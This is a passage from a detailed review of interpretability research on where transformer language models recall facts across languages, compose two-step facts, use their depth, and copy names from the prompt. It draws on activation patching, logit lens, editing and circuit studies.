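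Early language-specific processing overlaps with detokenization only in some languages. Even with a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each language, Harrasse and colleagues' models often received Arabic words in small fragments, and the layers up to layer 3 (of 12, counting from 0) worked on reassembling them, which is detokenization in the strict sense. When a word was a single token, features in layer 0 could already link it to its equivalents in other languages, which is closer to feature engineering. Zhao and colleagues found that all text, including English, needs the first layer, but that deactivating the early language neurons barely affected English. Much of the language-specific processing therefore happens in the same layers as the general processing but relies on different weights.

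In the final layers, residual sharpening and the switch to the output language both remove information the next token doesn't need, which fits the rise in token energy in Llama 2. But sharpening makes an existing prediction more confident, while the switch replaces the top prediction with a different word. In Wendler and colleagues' measurements, entropy even rose slightly as probability moved from English to Chinese. Lad and colleagues found sharpening on mostly English text, where there is no other language to switch to, so translation can't be the cause of that stage. The last tenth of the layers seems to do both when the prompt requires both.

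## Facts asked in other languages: two depth layouts in one prompt

A factual question in Spanish combines both layouts in one prompt. As in English, the model has to enrich a name and extract the answer. It also has to read and write Spanish, which models tend to do in their first and last layers. If each job has its own layers, the recall steps should stay in the same layers as in English, with language steps added around them. If the jobs need the same layers, some recall steps should move or fail.

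### When the language reaches the last token

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied XGLM (32 layers), EuroLLM (42 layers) and mT5, which has a 24-layer encoder that reads the prompt and a 24-layer decoder that writes the answer. They used facts that each model answers correctly, in English and ten other languages, including Russian, Korean and Arabic. At each layer, they copied the last token's vector from an English prompt into a second prompt and recorded the new answer. The answer's spelling shows its language.

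| Copied from | Copied into | Telling answer | What the vector carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | The relation, but no answer yet |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es | París (Spanish) | The relation, but no language yet |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es | Berlin (English) | The relation and the language, but no answer yet |

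In XGLM and EuroLLM, the Spanish "París" appeared at earlier layers than the English "Berlin". The relation therefore reaches the last token first, followed by the output language, and then extraction occurs. If the model instead determined the answer before the language, copying in the third pairing should often produce "París", the English prompt's answer in the second prompt's language. With Russian as the second language, EuroLLM gave the English prompt's answer in Russian on only 4.6% of prompts, and the second prompt's answer in English on 63.5%.

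The experiment also shows that names in different languages are largely interchangeable. A vector built from an English prompt could extract the right capital from a Russian or Korean name, so enrichment probably produces similar results in each language. The copied vector always came from English, which may be these models' default, so it is less certain that a vector from a Russian prompt would carry Russian with it.

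Fierro and colleagues present this order as different from the one Dumas and colleagues found for translation in Llama 2. I think the difference is mostly in terminology, because in translation the output language is part of the relation (e.g. "into Italian"). In both studies, the output language arrives before the content of the answer.

In mT5, the relation and the language reach the last token at about the same time, in decoder layers 15–21. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this happens because the decoder can read the encoder's finished vectors at every layer, so there is no benefit to collecting the relation and the language in stages. The two-step order may therefore come from the architecture of decoder-only models, where the vectors at earlier tokens are still changing while the last token reads them.

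### One question in English and in Spanish

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares English with Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, numbered from 0. Its dataset has 477 facts in each language. The table applies the paper's average results to one question.

| Layers | Relative depth | "The main religion practiced in Thailand is" | "La religión principal practicada en Tailandia es el" | Change |
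|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | n/a | MLPs load facts at "Thailand" | MLPs load facts at "Tailandia" | Probably none |
| 10–20 | 0.39–0.75 | Attention carries the relation and the country to the last token | The same | Same depth, weaker |
| 15–21 | 0.57–0.79 | The model extracts "Buddhism" | The model extracts "Buddhism", in English | Same depth, weaker |
| 22–27 | 0.82–1.00 | "Buddhism" stays on top | MLPs raise "budismo" above "Buddhism" | Added |

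The evidence for the first row comes from the work on English prompts and the interchangeable names in XGLM and EuroLLM, because Lu and colleagues left the early layers largely unexplored. For the second row, they blocked the last token's attention to the subject and relation words, six layers at a time. The damage occurred in layers 10–20 for both English and non-English prompts. At layer 16, the logit lens ranked the relation word (here "religion") first on 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of non-English prompts.

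So the Spanish prompt goes through the same recall steps as the English prompt, at the same layers but more weakly. It also has a conversion step in the last six layers, which the English prompt doesn't need. This step fits easily there because English recall has mostly finished by layer 21.

### Right answer, wrong output

Llama 3.2 3B answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. Lu and colleagues examined the failures with the logit lens at layer 21. In 21.7% of them, the correct English answer was the top prediction, but the model then failed to translate it correctly into the question's language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer was not the top prediction.

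Each kind of failure has its own vector, which is added to the last token's residual stream. The translation vector is the average difference in activations between prompts that ask for a word's translation and prompts that ask for a fact. Adding it at layer 21 raised the share of correctly converted answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. The recall vector is the average activation over prompts that begin with five solved examples, and it works best at layer 3. Neither vector depends on the fact or the language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on held-out prompts.

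| Language | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
| French | 46.4 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 |
| Spanish | 36.2 | 41.2 | 54.0 | 52.8 |
| English | 61.3 | 58.9 | 72.2 | 63.7 |

The recall vector also improved results on English prompts by 11 points, so part of its effect is probably a general signal that the task is to recall a fact, which a base model given no examples can miss in any language. Removing the five attention heads most important for each type of fact in English gives better evidence that language matters. This lowered accuracy on non-English prompts that the model had answered correctly but made almost no difference on those it had got wrong. The model seems to use the English recall heads when it succeeds in other languages,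 but not when it fails.

Some failures may begin still earlier, with the subject's name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 17 languages. A model's ability to translate subjects' names between two languages correlated above 0.7 with how often it got the same fact right in both. Putting the English name into the prompt improved recall, especially in models trained mostly on English.

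The last layers can also fail by promoting a wrong answer rather than mistranslating the right one. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B for the capital of Canada in Chinese. The logit lens showed "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Toronto is not a translation of Ottawa, so the last layers must have promoted a different answer. On average across the failures they studied, the wrong word overtook the right one only in those layers.

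The type of failure may depend on the language's script. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) examined OLMo 2 7B, a model trained mainly on English. In languages that share English's script, the model often gave the right answer in English, such as "London" instead of "Londres". In languages with other scripts, such as Chinese, it more often answered in the right language with the wrong fact. The most common failure in every language was an incoherent answer, such as a random number.

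### Does conversion run out of layers?

An answer can appear in one layer and disappear in a later one for two possible reasons. Conversion into the prompt's language may happen in its own layers and fail there, or recall may finish too late to leave enough layers for conversion.

Most of the evidence favours the first. The translation vector corrected many answers without giving the model any extra layers. When Lu and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to translate the same words outright, it used the same layers as during recall, 22–27, but it used them differently, with MLP activations whose average cosine similarity to those during recall was only 0.5.

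Wang, Adel and colleagues bypassed the last layers of Llama 2 7B with a linear map from layer 30 to the final layer, fitted separately for each language on prompts the model had answered correctly. This raised accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM 560M, a map from layer 21 raised it from 43.2% to 51.7%. If a single matrix can finish the conversion better than the layers it replaces, lack of depth is unlikely to be the problem, at least by that point in the model.

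In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) directly measured when models switch languages, though for single-word translation instead of facts. Across 108 language pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B switched to the target language in about the last four layers. If a late switch left too few layers to finish the task, the layer of the switch should correlate with accuracy, but it did not. This is a weak test, because the switch varied only within those four layers.

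Lu and colleagues' appendix contains a hint of the opposite. The 21.7% figure depends on reading the model at layer 21. The English answer ranked first in 24.6% of the failures at layer 25 and in 51% at layer 26. So hundreds of English answers seem to appear with only one layer left, too late for the model to translate them. I don't put much weight on this, because Lu and colleagues counted any token that appeared inside the English answer as correct, so stray fragments could pass. A direct test would compare facts that a model extracts early with facts it extracts late, in the same language.

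Facts and language may instead compete for directions in the residual stream. For each topic and language, *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) measures how much the directions that encode facts in English overlap with those that encode the language. More overlap generally went with lower accuracy, though how strongly varied by language. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) argues that when early layers have to join word fragments, as in Arabic, the resulting signal is too weak to trigger the circuits in the middle layers. This would fit the weaker recall in the table above, and of the explanations here it comes closest to two jobs competing for the same layers.

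Training can change where in a model conversion happens. Von Rad and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in 12 languages, with a bonus when all 12 were right. Before training, up to half of the attention heads most important for language were in the first layer. Afterwards about a fifth were, and the rest had spread over layers 0–10. Neurons specific to Arabic or Japanese became more concentrated in the last layers, while those for Latin-script languages shifted earlier. Accuracy on open-ended questions rose from 24.6% to 33.0% in the trained languages, but nobody intervened on those heads or neurons, so the shift may not have caused the gain. The larger models that Lim and colleagues tested may also have less to convert at the end, since they favour the question's own language earlier.

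### Or does the model not know the fact?

A more ordinary explanation is that models recall fewer facts in some languages because they were trained on less text in them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models are more likely to recall facts that occur more often in the training text, both within each language and overall. In Russian, they recalled facts that occurred more than 1,000 times almost perfectly. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) adds that disagreement between languages is more common for rare facts, and that it has shifted to new tasks as models have grown but has not disappeared. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), the answers of Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick still varied with the language.

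Missing knowledge must explain some of the errors, since Llama 3.2 3B also got 38.7% of the test facts wrong in English. But it failed on an average of about 80% of prompts in the other languages, so even if it failed there on every fact it got wrong in English, those facts would account for less than half of its failures.

The interventions are the best evidence that many of the remaining facts are in the model. Two vectors, each the same for every question, raised accuracy in Chinese from 2.4% to 41.8%, and a vector that is the same for every question cannot contain a specific fact such as the religion of Thailand. The method also worked on types of fact that Lu and colleagues had left out when they built the vectors, so the vectors probably did more than make a few common answers more likely, such as "mammal" for animals. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) gets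 a similar result by letting a model work through other languages before it answers, which raised average accuracy from 38.4% to as much as 50.6%. Accuracy on English questions also rose by about nine points, so making several attempts at a question probably helps in any language.

Wang, Adel and colleagues' evidence can't show how common missing knowledge is, because they chose failures where the model knew the answer in English. Their Toronto case also blurs the distinction between missing knowledge and failed conversion. A model that has read more Chinese text about Toronto than about Ottawa might know the capital in English but still tend to answer "Toronto" in Chinese. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a set of questions about Nigeria, could separate the two explanations. It asks in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Nigerian Pidgin and, in one condition, allows the answer in English. If accuracy recovers in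 that condition, the model knew the fact but failed to convert it into the other language. If it doesn't, the model either lacked the fact or failed to reach it from the language of the question.

In Llama 3.2 3B, most of the errors seem to occur because the prompt engages the recall steps too weakly. Missing facts and failed conversion seem to account for smaller shares, and a shortage of layers explains little of what Lu and colleagues measured.

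### Order, depth and component with two layouts

The recall steps occur in the same order as in English, and the output language joins the relation before extraction. The conversion step is harder to reconcile with the four-stage scheme. The model promotes "Buddhism" and then replaces it with "budismo", although the output language has probably reached the last token by then. This order comes close to counting against the scheme, but the logit lens may exaggerate the promotion of "Buddhism", as it may exaggerate the English words in the middle layers of Llama 2.

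The depth of extraction barely depends on the language of the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, extraction runs from 0.57 to 0.79 in English and in the other five languages, a range that includes 0.65, the depth at which Agarwal found the answer arriving in the same model. This is good evidence that a step can stay at the same depth when the input changes a lot but the task doesn't. The switch to the output language begins at about 0.82 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.88 in Llama 2 7B, 0.79 in BLOOM 560M and 0.91 in Llama 3.1 8B, assuming the layers in Llama 2 and BLOOM are numbered from 1. Three of these four depths fall within the margin for residual sharpening, and BLOOM's just misses it. All four fit the refinement phase of the three-phase scheme.

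The components that do each step change more between languages than the depths do. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention dominates extraction in English, as in GPT-2 XL, but in most other languages MLPs do much of it, and they do more than pass on what attention has found. MLPs also dominate conversion in Llama 3.2 3B, where restoring an MLP in layers 22–25 recovered 9.8% of the lost probability on average, against 2.7% for attention. Questions in other languages therefore fit the late MLP stage of the four-stage scheme better than English questions do. Enrichment is less consistent across models. Fierro and colleagues found the early MLP site at the subject in EuroLLM and across the whole encoder of mT5, but not in XGLM, even for English questions.

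## Questions that need two steps: whether harder computations use more depth

Recalling one fact takes a single lookup, but completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two, because the model has to find that John Lennon performed the song before it can look up his wife. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the second lookup has to come after the first. If each computation determines which layers do what, the model should use later layers for this question than for a question about one fact. If all tasks share the same stages, the second lookup may fall in layers that don't normally do lookups.

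### Finding the middle step

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Pythia models on 82,020 two-step questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model can sometimes answer such a question by association, for example if "The spouse of Imagine is" already produces "Yoko Ono". They therefore dropped every question that a model got right with the starting subject or the first relation missing (here, "Imagine" or "performer"). From the rest, they took questions where the model answered both the full question and its first step correctly.

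To find the middle entity, the researchers used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into a second prompt and lets the model describe it. The second prompt contains a few short descriptions, such as one of Samsung, and ends with a placeholder. If the vector at "Imagine" replaces the placeholder and the model writes about John Lennon, the vector counts as encoding him. The test is lenient because one success across three generated texts and all possible destination layers is enough.

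The table shows the mean layer at which each step first became detectable, with the relative depth in brackets (up to 0.03 higher if the layers are numbered from 0).

| Model | Layers | Lennon at "Imagine" | Information passes to "is" | Yoko Ono at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 12.8 (0.40) | 16.2 (0.51) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (0.19) | 15.5 (0.39) | 16.9 (0.42) |
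| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 10.2 (0.32) | 13.5 (0.42) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (0.34) | 29.1 (0.36) | 30.7 (0.38) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (0.17) | 11.9 (0.37) | 14.1 (0.44) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (0.14) | 11.2 (0.31) | 13.5 (0.38) |

The steps come in the expected order in all six models. However, Patchscopes detected the middle entity at the song's title in only 46–75% of the questions, so each column averages over a different set of questions. In three of the models, the answer appeared at the last token, "is", earlier on average than Lennon did. The last token may therefore receive partly processed information about Lennon rather than his identity.

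These depths can't show whether two-step questions use more depth than one-step questions, because they were measured differently. Patchscopes detects the first trace of an answer, while Agarwal's copying experiment required the copied vector to control the output. In Llama 3 8B, the answer to the two-step question, Yoko Ono, appears at a depth of 0.42, whereas in Agarwal's experiment the answer to a one-step question reached the last token at about 0.65, even though the two-step question can't really be finished sooner.

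Even the order is less certain for questions with more than two steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four steps in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. On two-step questions, they found the same order as Biran and colleagues. On four-step questions in Llama, the final answer became detectable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, earlier than the first middle entity at the subject (layer 5.6). They conclude that models recall likely answers in parallel and select among them later.

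A shortcut seems a more likely explanation for at least some of these cases. A model that hasn't found the first link can't derive the end of a four-step chain in about four layers, but it can favour an answer that often goes with the wording of the question. Liu and colleagues required the model to answer the question and each of its component facts correctly, which doesn't rule out these associations. But they found that disturbing the early layers at the last tokens damaged GPT-J's answers much more than Llama's, so GPT-J, the weaker model, probably relies more on such associations.

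### Knowledge in the wrong layers

Models often fail to combine facts they can recall. In Liu and colleagues' data, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59% of the two-step questions for which it could recall both facts, and 41% of the three-step questions for which it could recall all three. GPT-J correctly answered 44% and 27%.

Biran and colleagues suspected that the middle entity becomes available too late in these cases. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on average on questions the model got wrong, compared with 8.9 on those it got right. But only four of the six models showed the delay, and in one of those it was just 0.2 layers.

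To test the idea more directly, they ran a failed prompt, saved the vector at "Imagine" or "is" after some layer, and ran the prompt again with that vector inserted at an earlier layer. This method, which they call back-patching, sends the vector through the layers in between a second time. If the earlier layers hold the knowledge that the second step needs, the model gets another chance to use it.

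Depending on the model, back-patching produced the right answer in 32–66% of the failed questions when applied at the song's title, and in 36–62% when applied at the last token. At the last token, it worked best when the vector moved from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts. But a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs. Some patches may have disturbed the model in a way that happened to produce the right answer, and nobody could choose the right pair without knowing that answer. The rates are best read as an upper limit on the share of failures caused by running out of suitable layers.

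Yu and colleagues turned the same idea into a trained component, back attention, which lets a lower layer read the vectors of higher layers. In a one-layer transformer, where this amounts to a second pass through the same layer, it raised accuracy from 83.8% to 93.8%. Adding a second layer instead raised it to 92.5%.

Editing experiments give better evidence about where the knowledge has to be. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to change one fact at a time in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and then asked the model two-step questions such as "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The edited fact was either the one needed first (which building is tallest) or the one needed second (where that building stands). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the edited fact was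 tested on its own in a new wording and when it was tested as part of the two-step question.

| Edited layer | First fact alone | First fact in two steps | Second fact alone | Second fact in two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

An edited second fact works better in two-step questions when the edit is made in a deeper layer, even though deep edits hold up much worse when a question is reworded. For second facts, the ratio of two-step accuracy to accuracy on the fact alone rises from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20, while for first facts it falls from 31% to 10%. So an edit at layer 5 lets the model answer a direct question about the second fact, but is usually too early for the model to use in a two-step question. Copying the edit into six layers between 5 and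 20 raised two-step accuracy for second facts to 39.8%, but it also changed many unrelated facts.

Ordinary facts may be less confined to particular layers than edited ones. The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found would let a second lookup start in a late layer, which may be why models answer two-step questions correctly as often as they do.

Missing knowledge in the late layers can't explain every failure, because models also fail when the prompt supplies all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt gives three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asks a question that needs one of each. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The models must therefore have had trouble chaining the two facts.

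### Two measures of depth use

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether harder questions use later layers, working mainly with Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much the computations at later tokens changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects on later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token.

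To compare questions, they combined the importance *e* of every layer *l* into a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score stayed flat as questions required more steps and across difficulty levels of competition maths problems, with 20 examples for each level. In a separate test on a sum, the model used every number until about the middle of its layers, with no delay for the later ones. This agrees with the finding that Llama 3 8B can add three numbers without storing a partial sum at an earlier token.

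Addition is a poor test of whether models compose results, because the model doesn't have to add the first two numbers before adding the third. Questions with several factual steps are a better test, but the depth score isn't sensitive enough to detect the kind of change the Patchscopes results suggest. If layers 1 to 40 of an 80-layer model were equally important for a one-step question, the score would be 20.5. If a second lookup doubled the importance of layers 28 to 31, the score would rise only to 21.3. With 20 examples, a difference that small would be hard to distinguish from noise.

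In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion by measuring when a prediction forms. They used the tuned lens, the trained version of the logit lens, on GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In Pythia's first layer, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the", compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced about 80% of those early guesses. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine".

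They also found that easier predictions settle sooner:

- Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 in Pythia and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so near layer 20. Both models have 32 layers.
- Correct one-token answers to factual questions first reached the top at around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both.
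- In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token appeared at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12.
- On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the choice between them came later.

The result for determiners is only weak evidence that depth depends on difficulty. If a model's default guess is "the", it will be right early whenever the next word happens to be "the", without any computation specific to that sentence. Gupta and colleagues also checked the layer at which each word became the top prediction for the last time and found a similar pattern, but a default guess that is never replaced would produce that pattern too. The multi-token answers are better evidence, because once the model has written "New", it needs little computation to predict "York".

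The depth score averages over the layers that matter for later tokens, while the tuned lens gives the layer at which one token's prediction becomes readable. A harder question could therefore delay the readable answer without changing the score much. Gupta and colleagues also compared kinds of tokens, not chains of dependent steps, so their results don't show that a model uses more layers to reach the second step.

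The choice of measure can matter more than the task. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares everyday reasoning, school maths and competition maths in Qwen 2.5 models. In the 14-billion-parameter base model, layers switched from removing information to strengthening it at relative depths of 0.58, 0.65 and 0.65 for the three tasks. The logit lens's five top tokens began to overlap with the final ones at 0.96 for all three. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which removes layers to see which tasks the model then does worse on, also concludes that the answer depends heavily on the metric, the task and the model.

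The most direct test changes only the number of steps and keeps the answer to one token. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests models on family stories with two to ten relationships to combine, ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In most of the smaller models, the correct answer became readable at about the same layer for short and long stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and the largest Phi model trained for reasoning, it became readable several layers earlier for short stories. Patching experiments showed that models also used a wider range of layers to pass information between tokens in longer stories.

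These results suggest that some pretrained models use a little more depth on harder questions, but far too little to give each step its own group of layers. Curth and colleagues found a much clearer effect when they trained every weight of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. Answers to harder stories then appeared in later layers, but the models lost their general ability to predict text. When they trained only a small adjustment to the attention weights, the models kept that ability but solved all stories at similar depths. The need to predict ordinary text may therefore limit which layers a model can use for chains.

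### Matching layers across models

A fixed layout could still leave larger models with more room for extra steps. To find out what they do with it, Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vectors from the smaller model's, and measured the relative error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert h_l^{14B} - f_{lm}(h_m^{1.5B}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{14B} \rVert}$$

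Here *m* is a layer of the small model, *l* is a layer of the large one, and *f* is the map for that pair. The error was lowest when both layers were at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the small model would best match a layer near 24 in the large one. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computations over more layers. This is the main evidence for comparing models by relative depth, but it comes from one pair of models in the same family.

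The number of layers a single step takes may not scale in the same way. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave models short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and asked for the value of D. Thirteen base models reliably followed chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. When they traced how the model uses one link in such a chain, the link's token stopped mattering over a span of about 7 layers, whether the model had 16 layers or 64. That span is 0.44 of the smaller model's depth but 0.11 of the larger one's.

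OLMo 3 7B, with 32 layers, and OLMo 3 32B, with 64, both followed chains of about 2.6 lines, although the larger model should have room for more steps if each step takes a fixed number of layers. The location of this processing scaled roughly with model size, so relative depth is a better guide to where a step happens than to how many layers it takes.

Jin and colleagues also found that the model could use its unused layers to follow these chains. They trained a small adjustment to the vectors entering layer 14 of Qwen3 8B (36 layers, counting from 0) without changing the model's own weights. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%. The adjustment acts on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads and MLPs must have carried the information along the chain. The same kind of adjustment let the model follow 20.5 lines when placed at layer 20 but only 5.2 at layer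 21, so it has to come while enough middle layers remain.

### Models trained on chains

Models can learn to use successive layers for successive steps if their training requires it. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts and questions with two, three or four steps. In a model that had learned four-step questions, changing the first intermediate entity had the greatest effect at the first layer, and changing the second had an effect mainly at the second and third. Changes to later entities had their effects in deeper layers. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), models trained on logical deduction matched the accuracy of written-out reasoning on problems of up to six steps when they had as many as 128 layers.

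Yao and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of layers *L* needed for *k* steps, assuming that attention doesn't depend on the entity in the question:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here *p* is the number of bits per value, *d* the size of the vectors and *H* the number of heads. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, but it is far too loose to explain the four-step result. For a model the size of GPT-2 small (768 dimensions and 12 heads) with 16-bit values, the bound requires a second layer only beyond about 1.2 million steps.

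The amount of training data is a more practical limit. On the larger set of facts, three-step questions needed 10 times as many training examples as two-step questions, and four-step questions needed 100 times as many. Training on easier questions first reduced the multiple for four-step questions to 5 times. Ordinary text probably contains too few long chains that a reader has to solve in a single step, which would explain why pretrained models don't develop this layout on their own.

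### A forced order in a fixed layout

On two-step questions, the order of computation fits the four-stage scheme, since features of the song and its performer form first and the prediction comes last. Most of this order is forced because the second lookup depends on the first. The early answers on four-step questions don't follow this order, but if they come from shortcuts, the model isn't carrying out the chain in reverse.

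The depths fit reasonably well too. Lennon appears at 0.14 to 0.34 and Yoko Ono at 0.38 to 0.51, within the margin for feature engineering. Information passes between them at 0.31 to 0.40, close enough to the midpoint for the four-stage scheme but within the three-phase scheme's compression phase, as it did for single facts. The second lookup has to start later than it would in a direct question about Lennon. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average name needs no further processing after a relative depth of 0.18, while in Llama 3 8B the middle entity appears only at 0.28. This is evidence that a step can move within a stage depending on what the computation needs. The failures and the editing results suggest that a step is more likely to fail when it moves later, because the later layers often lack the knowledge it requires.

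Attention and MLPs fit the scheme better here than they did for single facts. In all six models Biran and colleagues tested, MLPs were more likely than attention to promote the final prediction at the last token when the model answered correctly. In Llama 3 70B, MLPs did so on 48.1% of questions and attention on 21.9%. When a question asks about Lennon directly, attention can read his wife's name from the enriched vector at "Lennon". In the two-step question his name never appears, so the MLPs at the last token may have to look up her name instead.

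## Tasks answered from the prompt: copying a name and learning from examples

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". A model can finish it without knowing anything about either person, because the answer is in the prompt. Other prompts teach a task by example, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". Here the model needs to know the colour of corn, but it has to infer the task from the examples. If the stages of inference reflect how transformers process any text, they should appear in both cases, even though neither requires much stored knowledge.

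### How GPT-2 small copies the right name

The 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary. On 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80% on the same task, probably because some other word can outrank both names.

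The circuit finds the names, rules out any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or a later head, while all other heads kept their original outputs. They started with the heads that affect the logits directly and worked backwards.

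The table shows the result for the Mary sentence. The head names count layers from 0, but the layer column counts from 1.

| Function | Heads | Layers (of 12) | Relative depth | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated name | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 1, 4 | 0.08–0.33 | Second "John" to first "John" |
| Mark the word after a name | 2.2, 4.11 | 3, 5 | 0.25–0.42 | "went" to first "John" |
| Detect the repeat using that mark | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 6, 7 | 0.50–0.58 | Second "John" to "went" |
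| Suppress the repeated name | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 8, 9 | 0.67–0.75 | Last token to second "John" |
| Copy the other name | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10, 11 | 0.83–0.92 | Last token to "Mary" |
| Lower the logit of the copied name | 10.7, 11.10 | 11, 12 | 0.92–1.00 | Last token to "Mary" |
| Replace the copying heads if they fail | Eight others | 10–12 | 0.83–1.00 | Varies |

The suppressing heads work by changing where the copying heads look. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the copying heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The suppressing heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. Swapping in outputs from sentences where one or both signals were wrong showed that the logit difference is roughly

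$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{position}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{name}}$$

Each *S* is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one. When only the position signal is inverted, the formula gives −1.32 (the measured value was −0.99), so the model prefers "John". The circuit therefore relies more on the repeated name's position than on which name it is.

A circuit that works by detecting repetition should fail if both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model wrongly preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect.

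### Attention makes the final choice

The three copying heads are in the tenth and eleventh of 12 layers. To check that they copy, Wang and colleagues passed the vector at a name through each head and then directly through the output matrix. For each head, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test skips the later MLPs, so the heads can promote a name without their help.

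Removing all three copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other attention heads in layers 10–12 took over. The copying heads also increase the probability of the next token on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they are not specific to this task.

The MLPs matter more than the circuit suggests. Removing any one MLP after the first had little effect, but removing all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs' role to future work. The circuit was also found in only one small model. Their preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium again found that only a few heads directly affect the logits, but not all of these attend to the two names.

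### Replacing the examples with one vector

Copying depends on the names in one sentence, but a task taught by example should depend little on which examples the prompt contains. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model compresses its examples into a single vector that represents the task:

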